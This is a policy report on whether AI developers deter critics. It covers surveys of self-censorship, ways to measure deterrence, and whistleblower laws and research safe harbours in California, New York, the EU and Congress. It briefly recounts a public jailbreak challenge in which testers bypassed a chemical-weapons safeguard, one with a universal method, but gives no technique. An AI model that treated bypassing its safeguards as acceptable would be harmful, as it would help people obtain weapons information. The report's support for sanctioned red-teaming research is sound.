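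The source of a reward affects what a critic can comfortably say next. Leike's job at Anthropic left him free to criticise OpenAI but made criticising Anthropic more awkward. Foundation grants avoid that problem but run out, and the AI Futures Project depends mainly on one fund and one major individual donor. Press attention comes with few conditions but usually brings no money.

Developers sometimes pay people who prove them wrong, at least when the developer has invited the test and set its rules. In February 2025 Anthropic asked the public to try to break a new system meant to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. Earlier testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal way around it. This time four people got through all eight levels of the challenge in about a week, one of them with a universal method, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000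 in total.

A bill that Menin has sponsored in New York would also give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon would probably get nothing from it for his warning about Anthropic. He told Mills that he feared the company would compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he had not seen it do so.

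## Evidence about criticism that was never published

News reports and court records cover people who spoke, so even a complete list of the penalties and rewards they received would not show how large any chilling effect is.

### Why the public record can't settle the question

In an invented example, 100 people each have a valid criticism of a developer, and 20 of them publish it. The developer penalises three of the 20. An observer can work out that 15% of the published critics were penalised, but can't tell whether another 80 people had criticisms they didn't publish.

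The 15% is also a poor guide to the risk the silent people would have faced. If all 80 were right to expect a penalty, the risk across all 100 people would be 83%; if all 80 were wrong, it would be 3%. An observer would see the same 20 critics and three penalties in either case.

A fall in the number of penalties can also mislead. Suppose the developer becomes harsher, and the next year only ten people publish criticism and two of them are penalised. Penalties have fallen from three to two, but the share of published critics who were penalised has risen from 15% to 20%, and ten more people have stayed silent.

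Some critics talk to journalists without giving their names. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, has documented six cases of named insiders and 16 of anonymous ones, and says anonymous disclosure is now far more common. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Growing fear could explain a shift towards anonymity, but so could growing press interest, since reporters now have more reason to call people who would never have approached them.

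### What AI workers say about keeping quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

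These answers are about internal meetings, so they don't show how many people withheld public criticism. Respondents could say yes because of a single meeting in their whole career, and the concern they held back could have been a minor one about accuracy. The question, as Mousicos reports it, also covered both the silence and its cause, so someone who kept quiet partly because the meeting was running late might still have said yes.

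The reliability of the 82% figure depends on how Movchan found its respondents and how many people ignored the invitation. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 workers, of whom 300 have kept quiet out of fear. If half of those 300 answer, because the subject matters to them, but only 5% of the other 700 do, 81% of the 185 replies will come from workers who have kept quiet, although the true share is 30%. A survey could also underestimate the share if the most frightened people don't trust it enough to answer.

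Nearly a quarter of Movchan's respondents said their company overstated what its AI could do. This is closer to the number missing from the example, because they all disagreed with a claim their company was making. But many people in other industries also think their employer exaggerates, and few would bother to publish that criticism.

Many staff at Google DeepMind in London signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One told the Post that even if Google couldn't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". These employees say they have things to tell the public and that the clause stops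 them, which is consistent with a chilling effect. But the reporters heard from people who were willing to talk, and colleagues who don't mind the clause had little reason to contact a newspaper.

Other insiders expect milder penalties than a lawsuit or dismissal. One told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. AIWI published both remarks in a campaign appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, so it had a reason to pick memorable ones. If the first insider is right, though, a count of dismissals would miss most of what employees fear. The signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter wrote more broadly that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind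 insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*.

Outside researchers have said less. The fullest source is still the informal conversations that Longpre and colleagues drew on in 2024, after several researchers had lost accounts. They wrote that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tests a model, then copy that person's methods. If so, suspending one researcher's account could delay work by others the company doesn't know about.

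It is very hard to find a named researcher who describes toning down a particular criticism of an AI developer. Admitting to having weakened a paper to keep access would itself be a criticism, because it would accuse the developer of intimidation, and it would also show that the researcher gave in.

In a better survey of insiders, AIWI and Coventry University are asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops them from raising concerns and how their companies handle those they do raise. No results seem to be public yet. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, which protects them but will make it harder to compare companies.

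AIWI also has to keep out impostors without knowing who anyone is. It will ask trivial questions that only an insider could answer and look for inconsistent replies. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee who reads both statements might not take part, and the sample would then lose the kind of person AIWI most needs.

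Research on this subject may itself carry a legal risk. AIWI says an AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels (Transformer, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

### Security researchers and legal threats

People who look for security flaws in ordinary software have worried about lawsuits for decades, and researchers have measured those worries more carefully. In 2016 a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, surveyed almost 700 security researchers and technology companies, according to the agency's *Improving cybersecurity through enhanced security disclosure*. FedScoop reported that the sample included 414 researchers from 51 countries, about half of whom worked independently.

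Of the security researchers surveyed, 60% feared legal proceedings if they disclosed their work, according to Wiley Connect's *Vulnerability Disclosure Programs; Device Makers Take Note*. Yet 92% said they generally coordinated disclosure with the company concerned. NTIA's report, quoted in Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*, concluded that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se" but might change how researchers disclose. A researcher who fears a company's lawyers might publish a flaw anonymously instead of telling the company first, so the criticism would still be published. The survey could not reach people who had left the field because of the same fear.

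In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) tested how companies respond to researchers who ask permission before looking for security flaws. Two well-known academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer products. Some companies probably never received the message, and some insisted on a phone call, which the experiment didn't allow. Among the remaining 53, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from two of 20. Only four people made the requests, so their individual reputations may explain part of the gap.

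Four of the 15 companies that gave permission wanted control over what the researchers published as a condition. An independent researcher who refused to start without permission would therefore usually have had to give up, and no one would have recorded a threat or a penalty.

The team's recruitment problems are also useful evidence. Two academics and one independent researcher agreed to help but later withdrew, and two of the three feared retribution from companies that funded their work or dealt with their staff. This is public only because the team wrote it down.

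Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed security researchers. They invited 1,369 people from public mailing lists and used 110 replies, or 8%. The invitation mentioned "challenges" but not the law, so people with legal grievances had no special reason to answer. Respondents rated five possible reasons for not studying a product, shown in random order. They were about one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with legal concerns as with the other reasons, such as lack of time or data.

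| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They had feared legal action over their research | 49% |
| Legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target | 38% |
| Fear had stopped or changed a project | 26% |
| Someone had threatened them with legal action | 22% |
| Someone had sued them | 2% |

Far more people changed their plans than were ever sued. One "sat on a vuln [vulnerability] for a decade", while another responded to a threat by doing "the exact opposite" of keeping quiet. The answers weren't fully consistent, since a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target. People evidently find it hard to remember why they didn't do something, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

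Fear of losing access may matter more to AI researchers than to security researchers, and fear of a lawsuit may matter less. A security researcher can often buy a device and test it at home, whereas someone who tests ChatGPT needs OpenAI to keep their account open.

### Scientists under political attack

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) studied scientists whose grants came under political attack but were not cancelled. In 2003 a Republican congressman tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, and failed by two votes. A congressional employee then mistakenly sent the NIH a lobbying group's list of 157 more scientists, most of whom studied sexual behaviour or drug use. The NIH reviewed the grants and kept funding all of them.

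Two to three years later, Kempner surveyed all 162 scientists whose grants had been singled out by politicians or included on the list. Of the 82 who answered, 51% said they now left controversial words out of their applications. One wrote "women at risk" instead of "sex workers". Another 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and four had changed jobs, including one who left academic research. About 10% said the attack had made them more determined, although some of them had also started censoring their applications.

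Half the scientists didn't answer, so anywhere from 9% to 58% of the whole group could have dropped studies. Kempner saw bias in both directions, since eight people were eager to take part and three refused because they feared a subpoena for the data. She warned that her study couldn't prove the controversy had caused the changes, because the scientists were describing decisions from years earlier and she had no comparison group of similar scientists who weren't on the list.

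The attack came from politicians rather than a company, and these scientists were trying to keep grants, not to criticise the NIH. The study is still a useful comparison because changing the wording was three times as common as dropping a study. If AI critics behave similarly, some of the 20 who publish in the example have already removed their most damaging finding, and an observer would count them as undeterred.

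### Other reasons for silence

Many people keep a criticism to themselves for reasons other than fear of the developer. Some researchers may be too busy, or unable to repeat a worrying result they saw once. Others may share a concern but think the company has made a reasonable choice overall.

Some employees prefer to persuade the company privately. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. An employee who is silent in public may be arguing with a manager, and may go public later if that fails.

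Researchers may also hold back a finding because they think it would hurt people. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reviews attempts to measure censorship in science and concludes that worry about harm is a common motive. In AI, someone who discovers how to get weapon instructions from a chatbot might not publish the method because others could use it.

Workplace culture can keep people quiet even when nobody threatens them. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes 2026 research in which engineers recognised ethical problems but their workplaces kept them from acting. An engineer whose schedule leaves no time to investigate a concern may never develop it into a criticism that an employer would punish. The researchers plan a larger survey.

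These explanations overlap with fear. A researcher who would normally publish when 80% sure of a result might wait for 99% if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. If asked later why they hadn't published, that researcher could honestly say the evidence wasn't good enough.

### How to measure deterrence

The best evidence would come if one developer promised not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers and its competitors did not. Suppose outsiders publish 20 critical studies of developer A's models in the year before its promise and 32 in the year after, while studies of developer B, which made no promise, rise from 20 to 26. General growth in the field could explain six of A's 12 extra studies, and the promise might have caused the other six.

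Developer A might also have released a more popular model that year, so researchers should compare types of study as well as totals. An increase in tests that A's old rules forbade, with no increase in tests they had always allowed, would point to the promise. The other explanations for silence predict different results:

| Reason for silence | Likely effect of A's promise |
|---|---|
| Fear of suspension or a lawsuit | More studies of A that use previously forbidden tests |
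| Lack of time | Little change |
| Lack of evidence | Little change, unless the old rules had blocked the tests that would supply it |
| Agreement with the developer | Little change |
| Preference for private persuasion | Perhaps more private reports to A, but few extra publications |

Google may provide a similar opportunity. It has said it will ease the non-disparagement clause for new DeepMind staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Researchers could compare people who joined shortly before the change with people who joined shortly after, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. They would probably need an anonymous survey, because too few current employees criticise Google publicly for a count to mean much.

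Comparing academics' work before and after they lose a company's funding would be most informative if the company closed a whole funding programme for reasons unrelated to its critics. If it drops only one researcher, that researcher's criticism may have been the reason.

A survey experiment could test whether fear of retaliation deters publication without waiting for any company to act. It could describe the same damaging test result to 400 AI researchers and ask whether they would publish it, telling a random half that the developer had promised not to retaliate. If 60% of that half said yes, compared with 50% of the others, the gap would be just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance. Both groups would be equally busy and have the same evidence, so differences in workload or evidence could not explain the gap. However, people may be more willing to publish in a questionnaire than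 they would be in practice.

Employees also need a way to admit to self-censorship without exposing themselves. In a method called randomised response, each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Suppose 400 people are asked whether they have withheld a criticism out of fear, and 240 say yes. About 200 of those answers come from the coin, so about 40 of the other 200 people, or 20%, were truthfully saying yes, and nobody can tell which ones. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with four if everyone had answered honestly without the coin.

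## What whistleblower laws and research safe harbours protect

The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains the government, not private employers, who can fire most American workers for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Critics inside an AI company therefore need a specific law to protect them. How much such a law helps depends on whom it covers, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what they can recover if the company punishes them. Independent researchers don't work for the developers they criticise, so they rely mostly on promises from those developers, known as safe harbours.

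### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. But the law does not protect an employee who reports a danger that is legal.

SB 53, the AI transparency law that California enacted in September 2025, partly fills that gap. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, but only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

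The protection for all employees matters most to people who dispute a developer's claims. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so any employee who reasonably believes the company has misrepresented its safety tests can report it to the state's attorney general with legal protection. According to LawAI, employees previously had no legal protection for correcting such statements.

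Reports of legal dangers have to meet a much stricter test. The definition, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
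- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition doesn't cover a danger to exactly 50 people, or ten separate incidents that each threaten 30 people, even though 300 people are at risk in total. According to LawAI, it also excludes a cyberattack directed by a human criminal, however much damage the attack does. Lawful activity by the federal government is excluded too, so the definition would probably not cover a complaint like Alex Turner's about what the Pentagon might do with Google's models.

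The covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. It says a court may have to decide. An engineer in the advertising department who came across a weapons risk would probably have no protection unless the company had also broken a law.

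California's AI law defines which employees it protects by their job, and lets them report a risk before anyone gets hurt. It is therefore not quite as strict as Luskin (2025) suggested in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, which objected that employees shouldn't have to wait for a disaster before raising concerns. Luskin was right, however, that the law excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and many ordinary staff.

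Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections late in the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the removal among several changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. The governor signed the bill later that month. The change matters because AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI thinks some contractors who work full-time for one company could argue in court that they are really employees.

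Under SB 53, covered employees can report a danger to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. Nobody has settled whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter. But the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person who made a report, and identifying them may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

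Employees who sue over retaliation must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. Judges can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if it loses. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000. LawAI expects that a successful employee could claim damages as well, but Luskin notes that SB 53 does not explicitly grant a right to compensation or back pay.

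### Should the law protect going public?

Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that California protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not to private groups or the press. The lists of recipients in both laws support this. An employee who relied on Luskin's description of SB 53 as protecting those who "warn the public" could lose their job and have no claim under the act.

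Bullock doubted that the law should protect disclosures to outside safety organisations but did not say why. An earlier article, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, offers a possible reason. In it, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. A report to California's attorney general carries less of that risk because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

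Campaigners Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that employees should keep their protection if they go public in any of three situations: when they have already reported the problem and nobody has acted within a reasonable time, when the danger is serious and imminent, or when they reasonably believe that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. They would exclude classified information. Without such a rule, they argue, employees must either keep using official channels that have failed or lose all protection by going public.

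LawAI's analysis found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could therefore follow every rule when reporting a danger without any authority acting on the report.

The case for going public is strongest when the danger is imminent, because people could die before officials act. The futility test would be harder to use, since employees would have to guess whether a court would agree that reporting was pointless. Bullock's worry about trade secrets applies less to outside evaluators than to the press, because an evaluator bound to secrecy can examine a document without passing it to a competitor. Lawmakers could therefore protect disclosures to approved evaluators without protecting leaks to newspapers.

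### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. LawAI notes that a danger of significant harm to one person can be enough. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but usually have to try to tell the employer first. Like California's laws, it does not protect someone who goes straight to a journalist.

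The European Union's whistleblower directive, which member states must write into national law, protects workers who go public after their report gets no proper response within a set time, usually three months, or when the public is in imminent danger. It also covers contractors, volunteers, and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. LawAI thinks protecting relatives would matter in San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

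The EU's whistleblower directive mainly covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, so it doesn't protect reports of every danger. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the directive would also cover breaches of the act. The EU's AI Office has a reporting channel for AI. Staff at OpenAI's or Anthropic's headquarters in California would struggle to rely on these rules, and Google DeepMind's London employees come under British law.

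| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Who can receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of law | Government, law enforcement, people in the company with authority | Lawsuit, court order, fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53's rule on legal dangers | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Catastrophic risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company with authority | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees |
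| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | Vary by country |
| Proposed US law | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people in the company with authority | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

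### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the last entry in the table, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

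That phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have about three decades of experience with it. Bullock and Arnold illustrate the standard with a company whose tests show that its new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass. SB 53's rule on dangers that break no law would probably not apply, because the damage is far below $1 billion and a human would be directing the attacks. Under the federal bill, an employee could report the danger without identifying a broken law.

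People who report vaguer fears would probably remain unprotected, since Bullock and Arnold expect the standard to exclude highly speculative future harms. Jacob Coxon's warning that humanity may lose control of AI might not have qualified even if he had made it to a regulator, unless he could connect it to a specific danger at Anthropic.

The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers to settle these disputes in arbitration. Many American employment contracts require staff to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and the public seldom learns what happened. Under the bill, a whistleblower could complain to the Secretary of Labor despite such a term. If the secretary had not decided the case within 180 days, the whistleblower could usually take it to a federal court and ask for a jury.

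The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has had broad support. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial resistance from industry at the time and noted that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had reacted favourably to similar protections in SB 53.

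Even so, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action on the bill since its referral to committee on the day Grassley introduced it. That month, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They wrote that the amendment added contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered them.

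The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but an attempt to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed by 50 to 46, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). POGO expected that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the Senate committee's text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), a comparison from mid-October, still used that text for the Senate. An amendment that never reached a floor vote would enter the final bill only if the negotiators added it. There is no sign that the protections had become law by early December.

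### What the bill's supporters would change

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who also helped write the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, want Congress to strengthen the bill before passing it. Their main concern is outside evaluators. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. A METR employee who tests Anthropic's models works for METR, so Anthropic could end the testing without breaking the law. An evaluator such as Transluce, which accepts no money from OpenAI, would find it even harder to claim protection.

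Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone a developer has given access to a private system under a written agreement. That would include METR and Transluce, but not an academic with an ordinary customer account. Sayidali and colleagues want protection for unpaid testers too, and point out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has for years rewarded whistleblowers who don't work for the companies they report.

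Back pay may also leave out equity. It normally replaces lost wages, and courts have not settled whether it includes shares that an employee would have earned later. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for a lost year would come to about $557,000, no more than the engineer would have received by staying. Including equity would double that amount. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly so that employees know what they could recover before they decide whether to report.

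Some employees could also lose the right to live in the United States, because their visas depend on their employer. The bill forbids companies from dismissing or harassing whistleblowers but does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting affected workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. If workers had to win their complaint first, they might have to leave the country before it was decided.

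They also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response, even a superficial one, and argue that the employee had no protection.

Another problem is that the bill protects people only after they have spoken. It would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but it would not penalise a company for asking staff to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 government report that found sweeping agreements deter people even when a court wouldn't enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission can already fine a company for imposing a contract that discourages whistleblowing, even if nobody kept quiet because of it. One such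 case ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI might have applied to OpenAI's old exit agreement before anyone had to refuse to sign it, at least where the agreement discouraged reports to the government.

These are campaigners' proposals, and some would have real drawbacks. A fine of 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, for example, would be a strong deterrent, but it might also make companies hesitate to dismiss an underperforming employee who had recently filed a weak complaint.

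### Legal and technical safe harbours

Whistleblower laws do little to protect university researchers who test ChatGPT. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two promises that developers could make to such researchers without a new law. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

A legal safe harbour would commit the developer not to sue researchers for good-faith work if they followed established rules for reporting flaws, which usually require them to tell the developer first and give it time to respond. A technical safe harbour would commit the developer not to suspend researchers' accounts or restrict their use of the model. Both would cover tests for any kind of flaw, including tests that make the model produce things the developer's terms of service forbid.

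Researchers would need a company to promise both not to sue them and not to close their accounts, since losing an account would also stop the research. The US Copyright Office's 2024 decision on AI safety research rested partly on a similar point.

If the developer alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did in 2024, it can call embarrassing research malicious. A blog post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written by eight of the people behind the proposal, describes an alternative. In a legal dispute, researchers would have to justify their conduct in court. To protect researchers' accounts, independent third parties could help to review researchers before they start, or at least review suspensions that look unfair.

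One risk is that people who want to misuse a model will claim to be researchers. A promise not to sue researchers is fairly safe, because it would not cover anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules, and a court can later examine what the person did. Keeping their accounts open is riskier, because they can do harm before anyone checks. Suppose a service has 1,000 abusers and ten genuine researchers. If one abuser in 50 claims to be doing research, reviewers will receive 20 false claims along with the ten true ones. They could handle 30 applications, but the company could not take every applicant's word.

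A review before testing reduces that danger but brings back some of the old problems, because researchers would have to wait for approval and a beginner without a university post might find it hard to get. Longpre and colleagues also argued that strict rules already favour malicious users, who ignore the restrictions that deter honest researchers.

Two developers gave researchers partial protection in 2024. OpenAI extended its legal promise to academic safety research. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks through its API if testers reported flaws properly, but it did not explicitly promise not to sue.

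Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by six of the same researchers, concluded that none of the seven developers they had studied offered comprehensive protection, even though many prominent developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to combining the two safe harbours. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's rules for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, and researchers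 the company has not accepted as evaluators get much less from it.

### Three people publish the same criticism

Suppose a developer in California announces that its new model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. An employee, a contracted evaluator and an independent researcher each test the model and correctly find that it refuses only 80%. Each posts the figure online without revealing any dangerous prompts.

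The employee has the most legal protection available, and California law would have protected a report to the attorney general that the 99% claim was false. But neither SB 53 nor the state's general whistleblower law covers telling the public, and the federal bill would not help either. If the test result was confidential, the company could also sue for breach of contract.

Reporting a concern to the attorney general as well as publishing it would help an employee, but only partly. Gitau and colleagues note that California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. That presumption would apply to an employee who wrote to the attorney general on 1 March and lost their job on 1 April. But if the employee had also posted the information online on 20 March, the company could try to rebut the presumption by saying it objected only to the post.

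The evaluator's protection comes mainly from its agreement with the developer. METR's current terms with Anthropic would let METR publish the finding, but Transluce's terms with OpenAI would not let Transluce do so if OpenAI used the model only internally. Even if the agreement allows publication, the developer can decline to renew it, and SB 53 gives the evaluator no legal claim.

The independent researcher owes the developer no confidentiality but has probably broken its terms of service by asking for help with weapons. A legal safe harbour would prevent a lawsuit if the researcher had reported the flaw before posting about it, and California's anti-SLAPP law might help to end a suit over the post itself. Neither would restore a suspended account. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but its employment protections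 would not help an outsider who did so.

| Critic | Main protection for the post | Protection that might be added | Cost that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Almost none | A conditional right to go public | Dismissal, equity not yet earned |
| Contracted evaluator | The right to publish, if the agreement grants one | Whistleblower cover for people with written access agreements | No further contract |
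| Independent researcher | The developer's legal promise, if it made one | A technical safe harbour | Lost grants or co-authors |

A year later all three apply for jobs at a different developer, which has read their posts and rejects them without giving a reason. The federal bill would forbid employers from blacklisting whistleblowers, which might help an employee whose former company had warned the developer about them. But the developer has never paid any of the three, so it does not appear to meet the bill's definition of an employer. Even if Congress changed the definition, each would have to show that their post influenced the decision, when the developer may have rejected hundreds of other applicants for the same job.
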